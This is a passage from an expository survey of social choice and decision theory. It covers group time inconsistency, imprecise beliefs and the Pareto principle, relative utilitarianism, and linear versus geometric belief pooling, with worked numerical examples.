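This is 0.2 for both spouses, so both want the change. At 0.7 it is −0.2, so the couple would refuse. The impatient spouse likes the extra days this year and the patient one likes the extra days at the end, but for someone in between, the loss in the middle outweighs both gains. With only two periods, the value would be a straight line in $\delta$, so it could not be positive at both ends and negative between them. Jackson and Yariv note that averaging the discount factors works in that case.

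The theorem resembles Mongin's impossibility results, with periods in place of states and discount factors in place of probabilities. Jackson and Yariv note this similarity but say that neither result follows from the other, because the sets of options differ.

In the theorem, a group is "time consistent" only if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both are postponed by the same amount. A couple with fixed weights violates this condition even if they carry out every plan they make. *Collective intertemporal choice*, a note on the distinction between time consistency and time invariance, objects that the theorem conflates different properties. A group could keep to its plans if its ranking of future streams were allowed to change from one date to the next. The couple can either treat the spouses equally afresh every year or carry out their original plan. The theorem therefore doesn't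 imply that every group with a patient and an impatient member will reverse its decisions.

Jackson and Yariv show that if the members value consumption in the same way and differ only in patience, any fixed weighted sum of their utilities that gives weight to at least two different discount factors is present-biased, meaning that the group takes the smaller reward when it is immediate but prefers the larger, later one when both are far off. The couple's discount factor from one year to the next rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81 and approaches the tennis player's 0.9. In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit $t$ years away is worth $1/(1+t)$ of the same benefit now. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting when they find it in individuals.

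Majority voting doesn't help. Jackson and Yariv show that the votes can form a cycle, as the three friends' votes on restaurants did, so the voter with the median discount factor doesn't always settle the vote. In one of their examples, three voters have discount factors of 0, ½ and 1. They compare the status quo with two plans that change consumption in three successive periods. Plan A changes it by +1, −6 and +6, and plan B changes it by +2, −6 and +3.

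| Discount factor | Status quo | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two of the three voters prefer A to the status quo, two prefer B to A, and two prefer the status quo to B.

### Planners in a laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked 60 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose on behalf of others. Each subject made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each choice, the computer paired the subjects at random, and each received the payoff that their partner's choice gave to one group member.

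The experimenters assigned each member a discount factor and used it to calculate what a reward would be worth to that member at different dates. They did not rely on the subjects' own patience, which is hard to measure with delayed payments because people can borrow and save. In two of the choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third received 80 cents whatever happened.

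| Reward | First member | Second member | Third member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105, postponed by one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160, postponed by one period | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximizes the sum takes the 105 in the first choice and waits for the 160 in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. Across all the pairs designed to detect such reversals, 75% of subjects were present-biased and only one of the 60 was time consistent. Just under a third chose as though they cared only about the sum of payoffs, and the others also disliked inequality to some degree.

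Nobody in this experiment had to wait for anything, and no group deliberated. Most subjects saw only the payoffs, but choices were much the same in extra sessions that showed the rewards and discount factors. If a subject adds up the payoffs, present bias follows by arithmetic. The experiment adds evidence that people asked to be fair to a group often weigh the members' current interests without regard to an earlier plan, roughly as the couple did in year two. It provides no evidence about how members with conflicting interests would bargain, or whether they could hold each other to an agreement.

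In *Consume Now or Later?* (2014), Abi Adams, Laurens Cherchye and colleagues analyzed records of couples' spending using revealed preference, a method that looks for any utility functions that could explain a household's purchases instead of assuming a particular formula. When a couple's spending over time doesn't fit a single consistent discounter, the spouses themselves may be inconsistent, or they may be consistent but have different preferences and be renegotiating. Adams and colleagues found that renegotiation could explain the behavior they observed, although two sets of preferences with changing weights can fit more spending patterns than one set can. Still, the finding means that inconsistent spending by a couple is not enough to show that either spouse is inconsistent.

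### Biases that no member has

Jouini and Napp (2009), in *Cognitive biases and the representative agent*, studied efficient groups whose members differ in beliefs and patience. The members share one utility function for money, with risk tolerance proportional to wealth. In the theory of syndicates, this is one of the cases where the group acts as a single maximizer for any fixed weights. Jouini and Napp asked what that maximizer would look like to an outsider who knew the true odds.

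Suppose two farmers with logarithmic utility and equal weights share a harvest. On a logarithmic scale, harvests follow a bell curve. One farmer thinks the average is one standard deviation higher than it really is, and the other thinks it is one standard deviation lower. As with Ben and Carla, the pair's probabilities are the average of its members':

| Harvest exceeds | True chance | Optimist | Pessimist | Pair |
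|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above average | 2% | 16% | 0.1% | 8% |
| One above | 16% | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| The average | 50% | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| One below | 84% | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Two below | 98% | 99.9% | 84% | 92% |

The pair overestimates the chances of both excellent and terrible harvests, although one farmer is only optimistic and the other only pessimistic. The pair's probabilities, plotted against the true ones, form a curve like a reversed S. Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory uses the same shape to describe how individuals distort probabilities. Jouini and Napp don't claim to reproduce the rest of that theory, such as people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains.

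The group's discount rate also declines over time, from the average of its members' rates toward that of the most patient member. This result holds when patience is unrelated to beliefs or welfare weights. If the vacationing couple had logarithmic utility for money, shared beliefs and equal weights, their discount factors for the next three years would again be 0.70, 0.53 and 0.427, even though they can divide money as they like. The tennis player would get 64% of whatever they spend in year one, 76% in year two and 85% in year three.

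Jouini and Napp suggest that one person's biases could arise in the same way, from different systems in the brain. To get the same distortion for every lottery, they have to assume that some of these systems are optimistic about whatever lottery the person faces. Such an optimist would expect to win whichever side of a bet it took, which no expected-utility maximizer with a single set of beliefs can do.

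## Groups with imprecise beliefs or incomplete preferences (from 2008)

The impossibility results of 1979 to 1998 assume that the group and each of its members have an exact probability for every event, but on many questions even experts don't. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine the French and British governments assessing a European climate policy. France thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and Britain thinks it is between 40% and 60%. Economists represent such a belief by a set of priors, which contains every probability distribution the agent considers plausible. If the group can also have a set of priors, it may not have to side with one member's belief against another's.

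### Choosing with a set of priors

Suppose Ana thinks the chance of oil is between 40% and 70%. A stake that pays her \$100,000 if there is oil has an expected utility between 4 and 7, while \$36,000 for certain has utility 6. If she is cautious, she judges each option by its lowest expected utility, so she values the stake at 4 and takes the \$36,000. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed this rule in 1989.

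Cautious Ana can rank any two options, but she violates independence. A stake that pays \$100,000 if the well is dry has a lowest expected utility of 3. A fair coin toss between the two stakes gives her an even chance of \$100,000 whether or not there is oil, so its expected utility is 5. She therefore prefers the toss to either stake, which no expected-utility maximizer would do.

Truman Bewley's model keeps independence and gives up completeness. An agent with the set of priors $P$ ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$ only when every prior in the set agrees:

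$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

If Ana follows this rule, she prefers the stake to \$9,000 (utility 3) and \$64,000 (utility 8) to the stake. She does not rank the stake against \$36,000. When $P$ contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary subjective expected utility.

### Cautious members with the same beliefs

In *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008) proved that cautious members generally can't form a cautious group, even if they all have the same set of priors. To see why, suppose both spouses in the vacationing couple think the government's chance of winning the election is between 10% and 90%. Consider the plan of going to the Bahamas if it wins and to Paris if it loses.

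| | Utility if the government wins | Utility if it loses | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis player | 10 | −4 | −2.6 |
| Shopper | −4 | 10 | −2.6 |
| Couple (equal weights) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each spouse faces a gamble and would rather stay home, which is worth 0. But the couple gets a trip worth 6 whoever wins, so it prefers the plan no matter how cautious it is.

The proof extends this to other weights. Write $f_E g$ for the plan that gives $f$ if the event $E$ happens and $g$ otherwise, and $V$ for an agent's value. In the models that Gajdos and colleagues study, each agent has a number $k$ for the event such that

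$$V(f_E g) + V(g_E f) - V(f) - V(g) = k\,\big|V(f) - V(g)\big|$$

for all lotteries $f$ and $g$. An expected-utility maximizer has $k = 0$. For a cautious agent, $k$ is minus the width of her range of probabilities for $E$, so both spouses have $k = -0.8$.

By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value for a plan must be a weighted sum of its members' values. Plans that matter to only one member show that the group's $k$ equals hers, if she has any weight. We can then choose two lotteries that the group finds equally good but that two members with weight rank in opposite ways. If the weights are equal, the couple's two trips are an example. The right side of the equation is zero for the group, but the left side is −11.2 for each spouse, and a weighted sum of two negative numbers can't be zero. So $k$ must be zero for everyone with weight, unless one member has all the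 weight.

The theorem assumes that the members and the group obey independence when the probabilities are known, and that each member has a preference between some two lotteries to which all the others are indifferent. It also assumes a weak form of the sure-thing principle: if replacing $g$ with $f$ in the event $E$ is an improvement given one outcome outside $E$, it can't be a change for the worse given another. Gajdos and colleagues point out that the restricted Pareto principle doesn't help, because the problem arises even when members share the same beliefs. State-dependent utility doesn't help either, because their models already allow it.

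A group can avoid the conflict by giving up the weak sure-thing principle and adding its members' cautious values. The couple then values the plan at −5.2 and stays home, as both spouses want. But it turns down a plan that is sure to give it a trip it ranks above staying home, which is odd for a single agent. The conflict also disappears if all the members rank lotteries the same way, as a team with a shared goal does.

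Zuber (2015) reached the same conclusion for a much wider class of preferences in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*. He requires agents to have complete, transitive and continuous rankings, to obey independence when the probabilities are known, and to prefer an act whose outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious agents can meet these conditions, as can agents in most other models economists have proposed for people without exact probabilities. Zuber proved that if the members' tastes are diverse and the group satisfies the strongest form of the Pareto principle, everyone must be an expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs.

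The table of the couple's plan helps to explain this result. The Pareto principle requires the couple's ranking to depend on the rows, through each spouse's overall value for the plan. The condition on states requires it to depend on the columns, through the couple's value for what happens in each state. Zuber proves that to meet both requirements, the group must add up the entries, using a single probability for each state. With any other attitude to uncertainty, evaluating the plan by rows and by columns gives different answers.

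### Members who leave options unranked

Zuber's agents all have complete rankings, but groups have more ways to combine their members' preferences when the members, or the groups themselves, can leave some options unranked. In the simplest case, everyone knows the probabilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) studies this case with agents who are unsure of their tastes. Each agent has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if all the functions agree. If the group follows its members' unanimous preferences, then, under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from every member.

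The group can be more decisive than its members or less. It is more decisive if it settles on one function for each of them and one set of weights. It is less decisive if the members know their tastes but the group has not settled the weights. Suppose the couple has agreed only that the tennis player should count between one and three times as much as the shopper. The Bahamas then scores between 6 and 26, so the couple prefers it to staying home. Paris scores between −2 and 6, so the couple can't rank it against staying home. If every pair of weights is allowed, the couple ranks only what both spouses agree on. (Some later writers model a single agent as a committee whose members have vetoes, which gives a ranking of this kind.)

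Imprecise beliefs also allow compromise. Danan and colleagues (2016) assume that the members and the group all follow Bewley's rule and that the members' tastes are diverse. The group then satisfies the Pareto principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, with no negative weights, and each of its priors is also a prior of every member with positive weight. In the climate example, the European Commission can give weight to both governments if it considers only probabilities between 40% and 50%.

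To see why, suppose the Commission also considered 55% plausible. Take a contract that matters only to France, which gains 0.52 units of utility for certain and loses 1 if warming reaches 4°C. France wants the contract because it is worth at least 0.02 under every probability France considers plausible. But at 55% the contract is worth −0.03, so the Commission would not rank it above doing nothing, even though France wants it and Britain is indifferent.

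The impossibility therefore disappears when at least one distribution belongs to every member's set. Danan and colleagues expect this to happen when members have different but consistent evidence, or all start from one model they don't fully trust. The Commission could even settle on 45% and be a single expected-utility maximizer that gives weight to both governments.

A single member with an exact belief can remove all this leeway. If Britain put the chance at exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use 45% or ignore Britain. If Britain put it at exactly 55%, which France considers implausible, the Commission would have to ignore either Britain or France. Allowing imprecise beliefs doesn't help the spouses who put the government's chances at exactly 90% and 10%.

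Nakamura showed that overlapping ranges are not enough if agents consider some priors more plausible than others. In his model, an agent ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$ when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + c(p) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The number $c(p)$ is zero for the most plausible priors and larger for less plausible ones, so a less plausible prior has to favor $g$ by a wider margin to count against $f$. Bewley's rule is the case where $c(p)$ is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. With diverse tastes, the Pareto principle implies that $c_0(p) \ge w_i\,c_i(p)$ for every member $i$, where $c_0$ belongs to the group and $w_i$ is the member's weight. Some prior must have $c_0(p) = 0$, so every member with positive weight must also have $c_i(p) = 0$ for that prior. If France considers 45% most plausible and Britain 46%, the Commission has to give one of them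 zero weight, even if both governments consider every figure from 10% to 60% possible.

These graded preferences can also violate transitivity and independence. Requiring the group to satisfy either one doesn't solve the problem, because the group must then follow Bewley's rule with priors that every member with weight considers most plausible.

### Following only some agreements

When the members' sets don't overlap, Danan and colleagues weaken the Pareto principle. The group must follow unanimous preferences only between options whose possible outcomes all members value the same way, apart from the scale of their utilities. If all members rank some pair of outcomes alike, the group's utility function is again a weighted sum, and its priors can be any weighted averages of the members' priors. The Commission could then use any figures between 10% and 60%, and this would still be true if France's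 range were only 10% to 30%.

*Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains that the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong is a special case of this approach and also leaves some policies unranked.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, separate how to weigh people's interests from what to believe by using events whose probabilities are nearly the same for people with very different beliefs. For example, Ben's density for $s$, the fraction of the tract with oil, is 1 and Carla's is $2s$. Ben thinks the first decimal digit of $s$ has a 50% chance of being odd, and Carla thinks it has a 55% chance. Her probability is 50.5% for the second digit and 50.05% for the third. A bet on a late enough digit is as close as one likes to a fair coin toss for both of them.

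Pivato and Tchouante require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only in the limit of such a sequence. They prove that the group meets this requirement exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions. The requirement doesn't restrict the group's beliefs. Their agents can value an option anywhere between its lowest and highest expected utility, so cautious and bold members can belong to the same group. A separate theorem shows that if the members and the group follow Bewley's rule, and the group respects agreement about acts whose two possible outcomes everyone ranks alike, then each of the group's priors must again be an average of the members' priors.

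These theorems allow the group to be an expected-utility maximizer, because it may choose a single prior. Like the restricted Pareto principle, they make this possible by letting the group ignore some agreements among its members.

### When members withhold judgment

Suppose the tennis player prefers the Bahamas to staying home, but the shopper can't decide between them. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, because only one spouse has a preference. But neither spouse thinks that staying home is at least as good as going. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, propose that a group should respect this kind of agreement too. Under their Pareto\* principle, if no member ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$, the group must not do so either. They argue that people who withhold judgment, such as by abstaining in an election, may have reasons that the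 group should take into account.

The principle again leads to spurious unanimity, even when members have identical beliefs. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both believe only that the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8.

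| Chance of state A | Reform, first politician | Reform, second politician | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −40 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −40 |

Neither politician can rank the two policies, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, and by the Pareto\* principle the group must not either. But with equal weights the reform is worth −40 to the group whatever the probability, so the group should prefer the status quo. Although the politicians share a set of priors, the first doubts the status quo only because the chance of state A might be above 0.7, and the second only because it might be below 0.3.

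Unequal weights can avoid the contradiction in this example, but if tastes are diverse, some other pair of options produces a contradiction again. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group satisfying the Pareto\* principle either gives weight only to members who share one exact belief or gives all the weight to one member.

They then limit the principle to options whose outcomes all members value in the same way. For any choice of one prior from each member, the group's set must now contain some weighted average of those priors. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile if the chance of state A is at least 0.7. One politician puts that chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is convinced that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Under the weaker Pareto principle of 2016, the group could still adopt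 a belief of exactly 0.8 and choose the reform. The new condition prevents this, because the group's set must include some probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

In that case the group can still act as a single maximizer, for example with a belief of 0.5. It can't if both politicians have the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Both might pick 0.2, or both might pick 0.8, so the group's set must contain both figures and everything between them. Oddly, a group whose members disagree completely about the odds can sometimes act as a single maximizer when a group whose members share an imprecise belief cannot.

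The companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), applies the unrestricted Pareto\* principle to members who know the probabilities but are unsure of their tastes. The principle causes no impossibility here if there are two outcomes that every utility function of every member ranks the same way. For each combination of the members' utility functions, the group must have one that is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If the group also satisfies the ordinary Pareto principle and all members have the same set of utility functions, the group must have that set too, apart from differences of scale, so it is as indecisive as its members.

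### The price of respecting more views

A group must still choose when it faces options it has left unranked. It could complete its ranking with a rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. But such a cautious rule brings back Ana's preference for coin tosses. If the members complete their own rankings in similar ways, Zuber's impossibility also applies again.

Suppose the Commission is choosing between a sea wall, worth 10 to both governments if warming reaches 4°C and nothing otherwise, and a project worth 4.6 for certain. The wall has an expected utility between 1 and 5 for France and between 4 and 6 for Britain, so neither government can rank it against the project. If the Commission settles on a 45% probability that warming reaches 4°C, it values the wall at 4.5 and chooses the project. It then acts as a single expected-utility maximizer and overrules no preference that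 both governments hold, but it ranks two options that neither government could rank.

If the Commission also respects the governments' doubts, under the limited form of the Pareto\* principle, it has to keep the whole range from 40% to 50%. It then values the wall at between 4 and 5 and has no ranking of the two projects. An observer could predict that it would prefer the wall to a project worth 3.9, and a project worth 5.1 to the wall. If the other project is worth between 4 and 5, the governments' beliefs and utilities don't determine what the Commission will do.

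## Rules that keep the group a single maximizer (from 2011)

The European Commission could rank the sea wall against any other project if it had a rule for combining the two governments' views into one probability function and one utility function. But when members differ in both beliefs and goals, such a rule must generally either copy one member's views or sometimes reject what all of them prefer. Economists have therefore looked for rules that preserve only some of the members' agreements, and they disagree about which ones a group should drop.

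### Keeping every agreement

One rule gives up the single probability instead. Keeney and Nau (2011), in *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions*, assume that every member maximizes subjective expected utility, but they don't assume this of the group. They borrow a condition from the theory of choices with several attributes, such as the price and safety of a car. Here the attributes of an option are its expected utilities for the members. Conditions of this type require, roughly, that the group's attitude to changes in some attributes not depend on the levels of the others. The group then values an act $f$ at

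$$V(f) = \sum_i w_i \sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)),$$

which is a weighted average of the members' own expected utilities. The group has to settle the weights itself. Keeney and Nau don't assume the Pareto principle, but their result is consistent with it.

This formula gave the vacationing couple scores of 8.6 for the Bahamas if the government wins the election and for Paris if it loses. No single probability and utility function fit those scores. In an earlier draft of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante say that a similar approach by Yves Sprumont has the same drawback, because the group's choices no longer fit subjective expected utility.

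The couple might not keep to its plan either. Once both spouses know the government has won, the same formula with equal weights gives each trip a score of 6. The shopper can then reconsider where to go.

### Between unanimity and the outcomes

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, doubt that a group should always side against spurious unanimity. In one example, a father can afford three years of university for each of his two children, or eight years for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child cares only about his or her own years at university and thinks he or she has a one-third chance of winning. Each therefore expects 2.67 years from the contest and prefers the guaranteed three. But if the father adds up their years, the contest gives eight instead of six, whoever wins.

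As in the duel, the members agree on one option while the other has the better total in every state. Many people would stop the duel, yet they may hesitate to impose the contest on two children who don't want it. Ceron and Vergopoulos therefore require the group to follow its members' agreement only when the outcomes, as the group ranks them, point the same way in every state. Their rule is a mixture:

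$$V(f) = \gamma \sum_i w_i \sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)) + (1-\gamma)\sum_s q(s)\,v(f(s)).$$

The part multiplied by $\gamma$ is Keeney and Nau's formula. The rest is an ordinary expected utility, with the group's own belief $q$ and utility function $v$.

Suppose $v$ is the sum of the members' utilities and both members have weight 1. The contest scores $5.33\gamma + 8(1-\gamma)$, compared with 6 for three years each, so the father rejects it if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. The duel scores $0.2\gamma - 4(1-\gamma)$, compared with 0 for no duel, so the group rejects it if $\gamma$ is below about 0.95. A group with $\gamma = 0.85$ would stop the duel and respect the children's wishes.

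The drawback is much the same as before. Apart from some technical exceptions, the group acts as a single maximizer, with one belief and one utility function, only if $\gamma$ is zero or the members share their beliefs. The rule is still a reasonable guide for a planner who dislikes both extremes.

### Averaged beliefs and rescaled utilities

The linear theorem of 2004 does produce a single maximizer, but it allows the weights to change whenever the members' preferences do. Brandl (2020) points out in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that the theorem can then rule out very little. If a group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, almost any utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

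Brandl fixes the weights with six conditions:

1. Suppose one member is indifferent among all options and the group is indifferent between $f$ and $g$. If that member comes to prefer $f$, and her new belief gives the outcomes of $f$ and $g$ the same probabilities as the group's belief does, then the group comes to prefer $f$ too.
2. Suppose a set of acts is so rich that, for every act outside it, all members are indifferent between that act and some act inside. The group's ranking within the set then depends only on the members' rankings within it.
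3. If all the members are indifferent among all options, so is the group.
4. No member can impose her belief on the group.
5. Small changes in the members' preferences cause only small changes in the group's.
6. Relabeling the members changes nothing.

Conditions 1 and 3 imply the restricted Pareto principle, and therefore the linear formulas of 2004. With conditions 4 and 5, they also ensure that a member's weight depends only on her own preferences. Condition 2 makes the weights constant and condition 6 makes them equal. The result, for the $n$ members who have any preferences at all, is

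$$q(s) = \frac1n \sum_i p_i(s), \qquad v(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}.$$

Each member's utilities run from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. (The theorem requires at least three members and four outcomes, and excludes groups whose members all have the same or exactly opposite utility functions.)

The formula also works for the couple, without anyone having to negotiate the weights. It gives the tennis player a utility of 1 for the Bahamas, 0 for Paris and 0.29 for staying home. The shopper's utilities are the same, except that Paris gets 1 and the Bahamas 0. The totals are 1 for either trip and 0.57 for staying home.

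But the rescaling makes the couple's choice depend on which other outcomes are possible. Suppose they add tickets to a tennis final, worth 24 to the tennis player and 0 to the shopper. The Bahamas is now halfway up the tennis player's scale. Its total falls to 0.5 while Paris stays at 1, so the couple prefers Paris, although neither spouse has changed their mind about either trip. Brandl accepts that the list of outcomes must contain the best and worst possible ones for every member, and that condition 2 loses its appeal if the list changes. An outsider therefore has to know the list to predict the group's choices.

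The group also overrules some unanimous preferences, as under the 2004 theorem. A further cost of averaging appears only when the members learn something.

### Pooling before and after the news

Dan and Eve run a market stall and care only about its profits. Dan thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.2, and Eve thinks it is 0.8. They agree that the barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so a fall is four times likelier if it is going to rain. The barometer falls. They could have pooled their beliefs beforehand and updated the result, or they can each update first and pool afterwards:

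| Chance of rain | Dan | Eve | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the barometer falls | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After, if they pool and then update | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After, if they update and then pool | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

With linear pooling and equal weights, the order matters. To see why, write $E$ for the news that the barometer has fallen and update the linear pool by Bayes' rule:

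$$q(s \mid E) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(E)\,p_i(s \mid E)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(E)}.$$

The updated pool is still a weighted average of the members' beliefs, but each member's weight is multiplied by the probability she gave to the news. Dan gave a falling barometer a probability of 0.32 and Eve gave it 0.68, so Eve gains influence when it falls. With those weights, the average of their updated beliefs, 0.50 and 0.94, is 0.80.

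If the partners return to equal weights, an outsider can take money from them. Before the reading, they would pay 79 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains, from a seller who will refund the price if the barometer doesn't fall. If it does fall, they would sell the ticket back for 73 cents, because they now put the chance of rain at 72%. They think the barometer has an even chance of falling, so they would also take a bet that wins them 3 cents if it falls and costs them 2 cents if it doesn't. Each trade looks favorable to them when they accept it, but together the trades leave them 3 cents poorer if the barometer falls and 2 cents poorer if it doesn't.

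Dietrich notes that members can exploit such a group too, for instance by delaying information. If Eve wants the stall to buy umbrellas, she should have the partners settle on a joint belief before anyone looks at the barometer.

A group can also abandon its own plans. In Dietrich's version of the duel, a cautious gentleman assigns utility 1 to winning and −5 to losing, while a reckless one assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing. Both assign 0 to not duelling. Either the cautious man is stronger, the reckless man is stronger, or the reckless man has a better weapon and will win. Both men then learn that the reckless man does not have a better weapon.

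| | Beliefs about the three possibilities | Value of the duel before the news | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Reckless man | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear beliefs | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric beliefs | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.01 |

Both groups average the men's utilities. By its original beliefs, the linear group should value the duel at 0.08 if it learns that there is no better weapon. It would therefore plan to fight in that case, and then refuse when the news came. The geometric group carries out its plan. (One need not approve of duels to want a group that can keep to a plan.)

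### Linear values and geometric beliefs

Statisticians have required pooling and updating to give the same result in either order since 1964, when Madansky introduced the condition as "external Bayesianity". As *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a RAND publication, puts the idea, the group's decisions should appear to an outsider like a Bayesian's. Dietrich applied a version of the condition to whole preference rankings. His theorem has three requirements for a group of expected-utility maximizers that is itself one:

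- When all members learn that an event has happened, the group's new ranking is its old one conditional on that event.
- If the members have the same beliefs about everything, the group is indifferent between two acts whenever they all are.
- The group's ranking changes continuously with the members' rankings.

If the members' utilities stay fixed and there are at least three states, the group meets these requirements exactly when

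$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c, \qquad q(s) \propto \prod_i p_i(s)^{a_i},$$

where the $a_i$ are not negative and add up to one. Oil companies with exponential utilities arrived at the same kind of pool by betting with each other. (Later writers have also used it to model neural networks as groups of agents.)

The proof for beliefs works with odds. Suppose everyone learns that the true state is either $s$ or $t$. This leaves each member's odds between $s$ and $t$ unchanged, and the group's odds must stay the same too. The group's odds can therefore depend only on the members' odds between those two states, whatever they think of the others. Write $G$ for this dependence. With a third state $r$, the odds of $s$ against $r$ are the odds of $s$ against $t$ times the odds of $t$ against $r$. This is true for each member and for the group, so for any two lists of odds $x$ and $y$,

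$$G(x_1y_1, \dots, x_ny_n) = G(x_1, \dots, x_n)\,G(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The only continuous functions with this property are products of powers, $x_1^{a_1} \cdots x_n^{a_n}$. The exponents add up to one because the group has to adopt any belief that all its members share. The argument fails when there are only two states, because it needs a third to compare. In that case linear pooling also meets the requirements, since any event the members learn either gives them no information or reveals the true state.

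When the members share beliefs, Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Learning changes beliefs but leaves everyone's utilities the same, including the group's. A series of such belief changes can lead from any set of beliefs to any other, so the same weighted sum applies when the members' beliefs differ. If the members' utilities may also change, the weights can depend on those utilities but not on the beliefs.

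The drawback is a much weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when the group's members agree about everything, including things irrelevant to the choice. The geometric pool could therefore differ from the estimate that both pipeline forecasters shared. Dietrich conjectures that only a rule that copies one member's beliefs can satisfy both his updating condition and the restricted Pareto principle.

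### Evidence that the members hold separately

Dietrich defends such a weak condition by arguing that people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone thinks that leaving the European Union will harm Britain's economy. Some believe that the government's advisers said it would and are honest. Others believe that the advisers denied it and are always wrong. Under the restricted Pareto principle, their shared belief counts as sound.

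Mongin and Pivato had found a case of this kind, complementary ignorance, in which members have different private information. Brandl illustrates it with a race between three horses. Two people first give each horse a one-third chance of winning. One then learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and the other that horse 2 can't. They can bet that horse 3 will win or that one of the other two will, and a winning bet pays each of them \$1.

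| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that horse 1 is out | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows that horse 2 is out | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Linear pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each person thinks both bets have an even chance, so the restricted Pareto principle requires the group to be indifferent between them. But their combined evidence shows that horse 3 will win. The linear pool still gives half the probability to the other horses, while the geometric pool correctly gives all of it to horse 3.

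Pivato and Tchouante add that nobody needs to ask the members for their evidence, because it can be inferred from which events they assign probability zero. Anyone who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted principle could combine their evidence instead. Brandl replies that members who can talk to each other and want the same thing would solve the problem themselves.

Geometric pooling handles the race so well partly because the evidence is conclusive. Suppose instead that each person has strong but inconclusive evidence against a different horse, and gives that horse 1% and each of the others 49.5%. The linear pool gives horse 3 49.5%, and the geometric pool gives it 78%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives 96%, as does multiplying the two beliefs without taking a square root. But multiplying would also turn a shared 80% chance of rain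 into 94%, which is wrong if both people read the same forecast.

### Zeros, descriptions and bad predictions

A member can also assign a zero by mistake. Suppose nine of ten members think a flood has a 50% chance and the tenth thinks it impossible. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 45%, but the geometric pool gives zero, and no later evidence can raise that figure. One member can therefore rule out a possibility for the whole group, however small her weight. Even if the tenth member says one in a million, the geometric pool gives only 20%. Dietrich assumes that at least one state remains possible for everyone, because no rational person can have conclusive evidence against the truth. This is fair for ideal reasoners, but a group of people or machines may contain someone who is certain and wrong.

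The geometric pool also depends on how finely one describes the states. Suppose only Dan sees the barometer fall, so he puts rain at 0.5 and Eve still puts it at 0.8. If the states are just "rain" and "dry", the geometric pool is 0.67. If the states also specify whether the barometer falls, Dan gives probability zero to every state in which it doesn't, and so does the pool. The pooled probability of rain is then 0.80, as if Eve had seen the barometer herself. Dietrich (2016), in *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, argued that Bayesians should often extend the updating condition to such private information. If the states are fine enough to include that information, the geometric rule meets the extended condition as long as every member's belief has some weight.

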